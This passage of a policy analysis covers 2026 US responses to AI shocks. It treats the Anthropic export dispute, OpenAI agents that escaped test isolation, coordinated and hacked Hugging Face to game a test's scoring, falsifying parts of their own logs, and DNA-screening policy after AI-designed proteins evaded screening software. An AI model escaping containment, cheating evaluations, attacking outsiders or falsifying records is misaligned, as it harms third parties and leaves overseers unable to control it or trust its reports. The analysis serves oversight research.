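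Other facts are harder to explain by the quarrel. The complaint came from Amazon, which stood to lose money on its investment in Anthropic if the company suffered. Amazon complained to Bessent, who had helped repair relations with Anthropic in April. Commerce lifted the controls once Anthropic had changed its safeguards and promised closer cooperation. Two weeks after the letter, the government also held back a model made by OpenAI, which had supported the June order.

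Lutnick may also have sent the letter to strengthen his own position. It restored his standing in the White House, and within days he was leading talks on access to advanced models at the G7 summit. Using an old law that his department already administered gave him a role that the new order had not. But these benefits do not prove that he sent the letter for that reason.

The Mythos shock best explains why the government was willing to hold back models, since it did so with two rival companies in one month. It does not explain why OpenAI received a request and Anthropic a legal order with penalties. The administration says it asked Anthropic first and the company refused. The House members asked Lutnick when officials had first raised their concerns, and whether they had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to respond. If officials made a clear request and gave the company time to act,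 the harsher treatment looks like escalation after a refusal, but if they did not, the quarrel becomes a much more likely explanation.

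## The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents and what followed

On 7 July 2026 the Trump administration cleared OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for general release. That week OpenAI was testing a model from the same family alongside a stronger one that it did not plan to release. Some of the *agents*, copies of these models that plan and carry out long tasks by themselves, broke out of the test and into another company's computers. The June order had set up a test of how well a model can hack, mainly out of concern about what people might do with it, but in July nobody had asked the agents to attack an outside company.

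### What happened

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the full extent of its models' hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

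On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said the agents had been looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who studied the agents' recorded reasoning, think the main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Either way, the agents were trying to cheat. The harm was limited. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) reports that the agents reached some internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face. They also got into four accounts on other services.

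The break-in overlapped almost exactly with the government's review of GPT-5.6.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's agents | The government's review of new models |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents begin leaving one another messages during training | Officials argue over who should test models |
| Early July | Agents cause an outage inside OpenAI | CAISI tests GPT-5.6 |
| 7–9 July | The hacking tests begin, and agents escape their isolated environment | The administration clears GPT-5.6, and OpenAI launches it |
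| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown AI system | |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | |
| 4 August | | Officials present the new testing framework to companies |

OpenAI missed several warning signs before its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the break-in about a week later.

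*The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a think-tank memo by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls the July break-in the first publicly verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own. Chinese state hackers had directed Claude in an espionage campaign disclosed in November 2025. Mythos Preview had also left its test environment, but a simulated user had told it to. The July break-in was therefore a capability shock as well as an accident. It fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than the Mythos announcement did, because it harmed an identifiable victim. However, it shifted much less federal authority than the announcement.

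### Who was responsible

No federal agency had a clear duty to deal with an AI system that acted against its developer's wishes, and there is little public record of what each agency did.

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The FBI declined to comment for Fox Business's *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, and no federal charge is on record.

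A charge would be difficult to bring because the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit who would not pursue a charge under the present law. Elimu Kajunju, a privacy lawyer, partly disagreed. He argued that the first company whose agents did this could plead ignorance, but that after several such incidents it is hard for any developer to do so. The June order doesn't make a charge easier to bring, because its criminal section asks the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to hack.

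The National Security Agency (NSA) has no publicly recorded role in the response, although the order had made its director the main judge of dangerous models. Just before OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had proposed requiring developers to submit their strongest models to the NSA. He said afterwards that the incident showed why this was needed.

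There is no public record of action by CISA, the civilian cyber agency, either. CISA normally helps companies after a serious hack, but by May it had already taken a secondary role on AI hacking, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). An industry source told Axios that staff cuts and uncertainty about the agency's future had left companies unsure whom to share threat information with.

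The Commerce Department's silence is more surprising, because in June Lutnick had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a reported weakness in one model's safeguards. No similar letter to OpenAI has come to light, even though its agents had broken into another company. Export law may have been the wrong tool, since it concerns foreign access and OpenAI had not offered the stronger model to anyone outside the company. In a letter of 13 August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked Lutnick why CAISI, the department's testing centre, still had no permanent leader.

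The White House had some leverage because OpenAI was seeking the government's approval in late July to release its most powerful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Officials could have made approval depend on a full account of the break-in, but it is not publicly known whether they did. The response on record is that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, was briefed and was "monitoring" the situation, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (23 July 2026).

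Members of Congress disagreed about which agency should take the lead. Besides Warner's plan for the NSA, one new House bill would give the main role to Homeland Security and another would give it to Commerce. On 31 July the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

The most detailed outside inquiry was private. OpenAI invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who spent six days on its premises. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report, though they judged that the report notes any important cuts. They also acknowledged that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of their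 drafting decisions. The investigation produced far more evidence than any public agency has released. But OpenAI could have refused it, and the investigators had no power to examine earlier incidents or OpenAI's plans for preventing new ones.

### What the June order could not see

Executive Order 14409's voluntary scheme is tied to a planned release. OpenAI described the stronger model in the break-in as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release, so the government's 30 days of access would never have started. A developer can ask about a model still in development but does not have to.

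This gap matters because companies use their best models themselves before anyone else can. CNAS estimates that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, and notes that no part of the government oversaw the internal models. According to Covino and colleagues, companies also had no federal duty to report an incident. Both groups proposed extending the order's scheme to powerful models that companies use internally, which would require new guidance from the White House but no vote in Congress.

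The order's classified test also measures only part of the problem. It would presumably have flagged both models for the hacking skill that made the break-in possible, but it would not have shown whether agents stuck on an impossible task would attack an outsider, or whether their developer would notice. The government's review of GPT-5.6 did not stop a model from that family from taking part in the break-in.

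Officials had eleven days to adjust the scheme's framework between OpenAI's disclosure and the 1 August deadline. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, described the result as a review 30 days before a model's public debut. The framework is secret, so it may address internal models, but the accounts that have reached the press do not mention them.

The framework reportedly requires a secure environment for models under review. Such an environment now looks less safe too, because in July agents escaped from one that OpenAI had considered highly isolated. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts evaluated, though always on a small scale. A government test site would need to keep its logs where the model being tested cannot reach them.

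The June order directs CISA to help outside organisations obtain security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. This was relevant to the attack because restrictions on the leading commercial models hampered Hugging Face's defenders, who relied instead on open models they could run themselves. In this case OpenAI itself gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted defenders.

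### A pact and a new name

The main federal response came on 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. After a White House summit with technology executives, Trump signed an order renaming AI, and the executives signed a separate accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

The accord is voluntary. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and by November his administration had not said how it would monitor them, according to ABC News. A Deadline headline quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) calls the pact "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice-President Vance used the unveiling to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The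 nuclear industry also chose to police itself after Three Mile Island, but its institute inspects plants, and no comparable inspector has been announced for the AI accord.

Executive Order 14434 tells federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in new official documents. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (Wiley, 2026), a law firm's alert, explains that the order does not change existing statutes, regulations or contracts, and that SI covers everything the current legal definition of AI covers. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new definition for Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Wiley expects any new definition to affect several laws, including those behind federal work on AI standards. A change of wording could therefore shift jurisdiction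 later, though this order did not.

In Baumgartner and Jones's terms, the order was an open attempt to change a policy image. Politico, as quoted by Political Wire, described it as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development". The new name could backfire because researchers have long used "superintelligence" for a future system that outperforms people at almost everything, and many warnings about human extinction are about such a system.

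### The testing centre moves towards the White House

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) within two weeks of the order. Its listed duties hardly changed, and its budget did not grow. ABC News puts its $10 million annual budget at about an eighth of the British institute's, while CNAS cites independent proposals for between $59 million and $100 million.

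The centre's leadership was unsettled. In April the administration dismissed its director, the AI researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Khanna wrote that many people blamed the dismissal on the administration's hostility towards a company Burns had worked for. After the next director resigned, the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, became acting director while keeping his main job.

On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays the report, in which a White House official blamed poor coordination with Commerce. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, Cairncross was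 helping to manage it in May, when his own office was proposing a rival.

The Associated Press's November account of the informal reporting line to the White House relies on two former officials. The Information had cited serving officials, so the two accounts probably support each other. Neither establishes that the three officials moved.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and had asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. The published part of the reply does not mention any powers the Force has over companies.

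Critics of the closer tie have some grounds for fearing that political officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Cairncross was one of the officials who told the centre to stop publishing in June, and an informal reporting line leaves no document that a court or a committee of Congress can examine. The administration also describes its aim as American leadership in the technology, so a bad result for a leading American model would be unwelcome. The Associated Press contrasted the centre's position with that of government car-safety researchers, who publish their crash-test results.

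Others think the move could give a small office more prominence, and perhaps more money. The June order had left the centre out of the leading roles, and its staff may have more influence if they sit near decision-makers. Britain's example offers some support for this view, since the chief technology officer of its AI Security Institute also advises the prime minister. But that institute has a multi-year budget and publishes its results. Tom Ridge's experience after the September 11 attacks is less encouraging, since he soon found his White House office too weak.

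The centre has probably gained access but lost independence. It would gain standing only if it then received money, a permanent director or the right to publish, and by early November it had received none of them.

### What the break-in caused

Much of this would probably have happened without the break-in, which at most made an existing plan more urgent. The White House began helping to run the testing centre around April, three months before the attack and at about the time of Mythos. The coordination problems given as a reason in October also dated from the spring quarrel.

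The September accord is harder to attribute to one incident. According to ABC News, it followed alarming reports of AI systems eluding their makers' control, and there were several by then. Johnson described agents hacking organisations as "seemingly routine" by early October and mentioned incidents at more than one company. DeLeo and colleagues' point about indicators applies here, because officials may have responded to the whole run of incidents as a single event.

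September also brought pressures unrelated to Hugging Face. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that AI could cause human extinction, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that when Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI on 10 September, he cited recent warnings about existential risk as well as the attack. The accord also came five weeks before the congressional elections, at a time of growing public anxiety about AI. A voluntary pact would have been a reasonable response to any of these.

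The timing suggests that the break-in alone was not enough to prompt the government's response. The framework due on 1 August apparently stayed the same, and the president made his main public response only after the September warnings. But this is weak evidence, since governments often take ten weeks or longer to respond.

The break-in's effect is clearest in the letters, subpoenas and lawsuits that cite it, none of which gave a federal agency new authority. When the contest over Mythos began in the spring, one office was already testing models for hacking skill and a rival wanted the work. In July, no agency had a comparable programme for AI agents that disobey their developer, or strongly wanted to start one.

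### California goes to court

State officials were quicker to claim a role. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had broken state consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). By the end of September, a private lawsuit sought a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI called the suit without merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

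On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The state alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the state considers the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. These claims were untested at the time of filing. If the figure of 80 proves accurate, OpenAI will find it much harder to argue that the July attack was unforeseeable.

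The lawsuit moved the dispute from the White House, which preferred voluntary promises, to a state and its courts. A similar shift helped end the Atomic Energy Commission's monopoly. California also had a reason to go beyond its own AI law. Covino and colleagues had judged that the incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the California, Illinois and New York statutes, and that even a required report would have been little more than a summary.

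OpenAI is based in San Francisco, so it cannot easily avoid California's courts, which can order a company to produce documents and make its staff testify under oath. Even before a judgment, the state could seek the internal records that METR and Redwood saw only on OpenAI's terms. But courts are slow and have no testing staff. A judgment would directly bind only OpenAI, though other developers would have reason to study it.

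## AI demonstrations in biology and the agencies responsible

The classified test in Executive Order 14409 measures only hacking skill, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. The August framework may cover more than hacking, but officials have kept its text secret.

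AI systems also gave cause for alarm in biology during 2025 and 2026, but no demonstration there started a contest like the one over Claude Mythos. Federal authority over biology changed in those years, but the order that began the change was a response to COVID-19 and preceded all the demonstrations described here.

### What AI systems showed

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make biological or similar weapons. In July OpenAI took the same step for ChatGPT Agent, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could give a novice that much help. Both companies added filters for dangerous biology requests and tightened their security. These decisions were precautions based more on forecasts than on demonstrated ability, and outsiders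 could not easily check the tests behind them.

The September 2025 preprint *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* provided firmer evidence by showing that AI could design a whole functioning virus. King and colleagues used AI to design complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect only bacteria, and 16 of roughly 300 designs produced working viruses. These viruses were harmless to humans, and the AI's developers had excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data.

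The following month, researchers from Microsoft, several DNA companies and other organisations reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software missed them. Many companies that make DNA to order use such software to compare each order with databases of dangerous genes. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the team helped develop a patch, after which the software flagged 97 per cent of the malicious orders. The team did all its work on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have functioned.

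On 24 November 2026 OpenAI announced that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, a task usually done by specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on designs that GPT-6.2 made with some help from specialised models showed evidence of binding to all five chosen targets. About 11 per cent of the designs bound, according to a UA.News summary of a *Nature* report. Such proteins are useful in medicine, and the announcement concerned a general skill, not a weapon. It came nineteen days after the main federal policy on synthetic DNA, so it cannot have influenced that policy.

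All four cases gave officials less evidence than Mythos did. Anthropic could point to flaws in software that millions of people were using, and software makers could confirm them. No responsible researcher will build a dangerous pathogen to prove that an AI system can design one, so officials have to infer the danger from harmless substitutes.

### Who was already responsible

Several federal bodies already had a share of authority over biological risks.

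| Body | What it controls or does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Health and Agriculture departments, through the Federal Select Agent Program | Who may possess, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins, and some of their genetic material | Statute |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Safety rules and conditions for the research it funds | Grants, and guidelines that date from 1976 |
| White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) | Government-wide policies on DNA screening and risky pathogen research | Executive orders |
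| Commerce Department's export bureau | Exports of listed pathogens, toxins and genetic material | Export law |
| NIST, also in Commerce | Standards and tests for DNA screening | Executive policy |
| CAISI, the AI testing centre inside NIST (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) | Tests of AI models, including for biological risk | Agreements with developers |
| FBI | Investigation of suspicious DNA orders | Criminal law |
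| Energy Department laboratories | Research and technical advice | Funding, with no power over companies |

The energy laboratories have biologists, secure buildings and some experience with AI companies. Los Alamos began working with OpenAI on biological evaluations in 2024. But no body in the table has statutory authority to require an AI developer to test a model for biological risk.

The government had also lost some of its expertise. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* relays a *Washington Post* report that a biological security team had about 30 people at the end of Biden's term. Trump's administration cut the team, and at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biological security. It also closed a separate White House pandemic office, which it reopened in spring 2026 after an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic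 Republic of the Congo. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that staff and budget cuts at the health department stalled important biosecurity policy work.

### DNA screening before the demonstrations

DNA synthesis turns a computer design into physical material, so specialists have long seen it as the best place to catch misuse. In 2002, researchers at Stony Brook, New York, made infectious poliovirus from synthetic material without starting from a live virus. In 2006, a *Guardian* reporter bought a short fragment of smallpox DNA by mail. Seven DNA companies formed a consortium that summer to agree on precautions, partly to head off badly designed laws. The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010.

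That guidance changed slowly. In January 2018 Canadian researchers reported making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. OSTP began reviewing the guidance that year, but the review stalled, and the health department did not finish a new version, also voluntary, until October 2023.

After ChatGPT's release, President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and told agencies to make it a condition of research funding. OSTP presented its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) as a way to manage the risks of AI. From 26 April 2025, researchers with federal life-science grants were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they followed the framework. General alarm about AI had therefore given OSTP influence over DNA suppliers before any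 of the AI demonstrations in biology.

Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on DNA screening between 2006 and 2018 and 18 since 2022. They explain the increase with Kingdon's three streams: a run of alarming episodes, proposals that had matured in industry, and bipartisan agreement on national security. Their list ends in February 2026 and includes letters, strategies and bills, but no federal statute. Seventeen of the 18 actions came before Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards in May 2025, so the demonstrations cannot explain most of the increase.

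A test without AI in May 2024 had little visible effect either. Edison, Toner and Esvelt found that 36 of 38 companies were willing to sell them DNA related to the 1918 influenza virus. The industry consortium called the test misleading because the companies knew the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### An order about COVID-19

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order opens with the dangers of gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new or stronger abilities, and accuses the Biden administration of overseeing it too loosely. According to Fierce Biotech's *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*, Trump justified the order with the theory that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory.

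Washington therefore saw biological danger mainly as reckless research, often publicly funded, and AI had little place in that view. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order stopped a Biden-era policy on risky research one day before it was due to take effect. The order gave OSTP 120 days to replace the policy, but the replacement arrived in July 2026, about ten months late. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the new policy ends federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the United States. It does not restrict purely computational work, even when researchers use AI to design new biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor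 AI in biology.

Scientists disagreed about how strict the research policy would be. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who favours tighter control of such research, thought officials could apply it in ways ranging from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to an extract in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

The May order also told OSTP to revise or replace the DNA-screening framework within 90 days, and to plan by November 2025 how to extend screening beyond federally funded research. The framework's purchasing rule had taken effect nine days earlier. Epstein and colleagues treat the order as rescinding the framework, while *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a legal review, treats the framework as staying in place until OSTP revised it. Some researchers were unsure whether even the voluntary 2023 guidance still applied.

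This delay is the clearest evidence of how much the demonstrations influenced officials. OSTP's new framework on this subject was due in August 2025, so it was already overdue when the AI-designed phages appeared in September and the *Science* paper in October. OSTP took thirteen more months to publish a policy, whereas Mythos led to an executive order in eight weeks.

### The policy of November 2026

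The White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026. Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out its main terms:

- Researchers with federal life-science money may buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from certified suppliers.
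- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more *nucleotides*, the units of DNA, with software that NIST has verified. They must also check who their customers are and keep records for at least eight years.
- DNA-making machines must refuse any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- A violation can cost a researcher federal funding for up to five years and can count against the whole institution.

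NIST, a standards agency in the Commerce Department, gains the most. It will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening systems for weaknesses by trying to defeat them. The 2023 AI order had given NIST some of this work and assigned the stress tests to the Department of Homeland Security, but neither agency finished before Trump cancelled the order. NIST took over the technical work five months after Commerce lost the leading role in testing AI models. The health department, which wrote the guidance of 2010 and 2023, no longer leads, so the alarm about biology did not strengthen the health agencies the way an alarm about hacking strengthened the NSA.

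Part of the policy restored a change the government had already planned. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* explains that the 2024 framework would have lowered the screening threshold from 200 nucleotides to 50 on 13 October 2026. The new policy takes full effect in October 2027, so the stricter threshold will apply about a year later than Biden's officials intended. The outside checks and penalties are larger changes, since the 2024 framework let suppliers attest to their own compliance.

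Critics accept the policy's direction but doubt that it reaches far enough. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes Drew Endy of Stanford, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but questioned whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt, one of the researchers behind the 2024 test, thinks determined people could still get around the length threshold. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy does not cover DNA-making machines already in use, and that people can alter a pathogen without ordering synthetic DNA.

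The policy also binds only those who take federal money, the same limit that the NIH's gene-splicing guidelines had in 1976. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* estimates that federally funded customers make up roughly three-quarters of the American market for synthetic DNA. A supplier that sells mostly to them may find it simplest to screen everybody, but one with only private customers has no such reason. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a broader rule that would make every company selling synthetic DNA in the EU screen orders or risk fines of up to 5 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The EU had not adopted it by October 2026.

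### Why no contest followed

Government action may have seemed less urgent in biology because researchers often published a remedy with the problem they found, as in the *Science* paper. The size of the repair probably mattered more, since Anthropic also announced a remedy on the same day as Mythos and a fierce contest still followed. A few developers of screening software could install the DNA patch, whereas thousands of organisations had to fix software containing the flaws that Mythos found.

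The remedies in biology are also incomplete. Google DeepMind has developed a way to mark AI-generated proteins so that DNA makers can recognise them, but it can help only when designers use a tool that adds the mark. NTI describes the method as a proof of concept in *Innovation Enables Responsibility*. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) warn that AI agents are now capable enough to make many current screening methods inadequate unless those methods are patched further. They work for Sentinel Bio, which funds efforts to improve screening, and they still expect screening to succeed.

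Biology lacked agencies strong enough to claim responsibility for it. The number of agencies sharing the field mattered less, since computer security was just as crowded and the NSA, the Treasury, the national cyber director and Commerce all competed for that work. The NSA had kept most of its specialists, whereas the administration had cut the White House biological security team and weakened the health department. In August 2026, Politico reported a new White House initiative on biological risks that involved the cybersecurity office and a senior health official. The cybersecurity office had gained prominence through Mythos, but biology was outside its expertise.

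Lack of pressure from industry is a weaker explanation. On 3 June 2026, the day after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, a large group published an open letter calling for mandatory DNA synthesis screening and record-keeping (GEN's *Open Letter* (2026)). The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) by FAI, a think tank that helped organise the letter. The signatories warned that the "knowledge barriers" that keep people from making biological weapons could erode.

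DNA companies had commercial reasons to sign. Those that already screen orders must compete with companies that save money by not screening, and AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal rule would give the companies that screen an advantage. AI companies may also prefer checks at the DNA supplier rather than at the model. But the signatories asked for a statute, which is the slowest way to move authority. The banks had a faster route through Treasury Secretary Bessent, and biology had no obvious equivalent to him.

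The lack of urgency is probably due mainly to the steps between a model's answer and any harm. An exploit is a working attack and can spread in minutes. A protein design or a viral genome does nothing until someone makes it, which takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Some experts cited by Epstein and colleagues have long argued that this practical skill remains a serious barrier, while others fear that AI instruction will lower it. As long as the barrier exists, officials can control laboratories and DNA orders without restricting the models. That would also explain why authority went to the agency that tests screening software. This explanation would be much weaker if AI agents and automated laboratories could do most of the physical work.

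### The anthrax letters of 2001

The United States has reacted quickly to a biological shock before. Within weeks of the September 11 attacks in 2001, somebody mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

Until 2001, the select-agent rules mainly covered transfers of dangerous germs between laboratories, and a laboratory that only kept them did not have to register. In October 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act barred certain people, including some foreign nationals and anyone with a serious criminal record, from having listed germs. In June 2002 President Bush signed the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act, which required laboratories to register and their staff to pass security checks. It also gave the Agriculture Department matching powers over diseases of crops and livestock.

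After the attacks, the NIH's annual spending on research against biological weapons rose from tens of millions of dollars to about $1.5 billion within two years. In 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and treatments. One of the first DNA companies to screen its orders also agreed after the attacks to test new screening software.

The 2001 anthrax letters had most of what the AI demonstrations lacked. People had died from a known germ, the law had an obvious gap, and Congress could enlarge an existing programme, so officials did not need to agree on a new institution. The letters' effect is hard to separate from that of September 11, since Congress was ready to pass almost any measure against terrorism that winter. The response also did not fit the source of the attack very well. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory,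 who died in 2008 before any trial. Much of the new money went to the kind of research he did, which put more people in contact with dangerous germs.

The 2002 law may still determine who governs synthetic DNA. In its advice to OSTP on the screening framework, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) urged Congress to authorise screening rules beyond federally funded research and suggested two existing statutes as the legal basis. Both come from the response to the anthrax letters, and they would put the health and agriculture departments in charge. The bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026 would instead put Commerce in charge and cover every company that sells synthetic DNA in the United States. NTI also prefers Commerce, with NIST testing the screening systems against AI-designed sequences, and hopes Congress will act early in 2027.

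## Which institutions gain authority after a shock

An alarm about pathogens strengthened a standards agency in the Commerce Department, and an alarm about hacking put the Treasury in charge of coordinating software repairs. Neither result was obvious from the danger. The table lists these two cases with the other five.

| What was shown | Authority before | Who gained | Instrument | Time taken | Out of reach |
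|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists could splice genes from unrelated species (1970s) | Nobody | National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Conditions on grants | 23 months from the published warning | Companies without federal money |
| Hijackers could use airliners as weapons (2001) | 22 separate agencies | Department of Homeland Security | Statute | 14 months | Intelligence work of the FBI and CIA |
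| Anyone could use a capable chatbot (ChatGPT, 2022) | Existing regulators, none responsible for general-purpose models | New AI offices in the US, Britain and the EU | Departmental decisions, then the EU's AI Act | 5 to 14 months | In the US and Britain, companies that refuse to cooperate |
| A model could find and exploit software flaws at scale (Claude Mythos, April 2026) | Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, by voluntary agreement | National Security Agency (NSA) and Treasury | Executive order | 8 weeks | Models that developers withhold, and dangers other than hacking |
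| Users could get around some of a model's safeguards (Fable 5, June 2026) | Commerce, over exports but not hosted models | Commerce | Letter to one company | 3 days from the model's launch | Dangers that don't involve foreign access |
| AI agents could attack an outside company unprompted (July 2026) | No federal agency | No federal agency, though the White House led an accord and California sued | Voluntary accord, lawsuit | 10 and 17 weeks from OpenAI's disclosure | Companies that break the accord, and developers California has not sued |
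| AI could design working viruses and disguise harmful proteins (2025) | Health department and White House science office | NIST, in Commerce | White House policy tied to research grants | 13 months from the protein study | Buyers without federal money, and the AI models themselves |

The time it took to give an institution authority depended more on the instrument used than on the size of the danger. A cabinet secretary's letter took three days and an executive order took eight weeks, while Congress took fourteen months to create a department after nearly 3,000 deaths. These dates can make a government look faster than it was, because an institution may formally hold authority long before it uses it. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House declared the June order's testing framework final on 3 August without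 disclosing the metrics or when companies would start using it.

### Four explanations

After a shock, authority might go to the institution that suits the new policy image, the one with a usable legal power, the one with technical staff and secure buildings, or the one whose leader the president listens to. "Partly" below means that an explanation accounts for one institution's gain but not another's, or for the instrument used but not for which institution received the authority.

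| Case | Policy image | Legal power | Staff and facilities | President's ear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene splicing | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| September 11 | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| ChatGPT | Partly | Partly | No | Unclear |
| Claude Mythos | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Export controls | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI's agents | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Biology | No | Partly | No | No |

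**Policy image.** The image of a terrorist threat led to a security department, and the image of AI as a hacking threat favoured the NSA. *Congress Should Do Something*, a legal commentary (Bullock, 2026), describes a remarkable shift in Trump administration officials' views of AI after Mythos, in the spring of 2026. These officials had spent months dismissing worries about AI and national security.

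But an alarm about pathogens should have strengthened the health department, which instead lost its lead on DNA screening. A change of image also doesn't explain why Commerce forced two models offline ten days after the June order sidelined it. In July the new danger was AI that disobeys its developer, and no agency matched that image.

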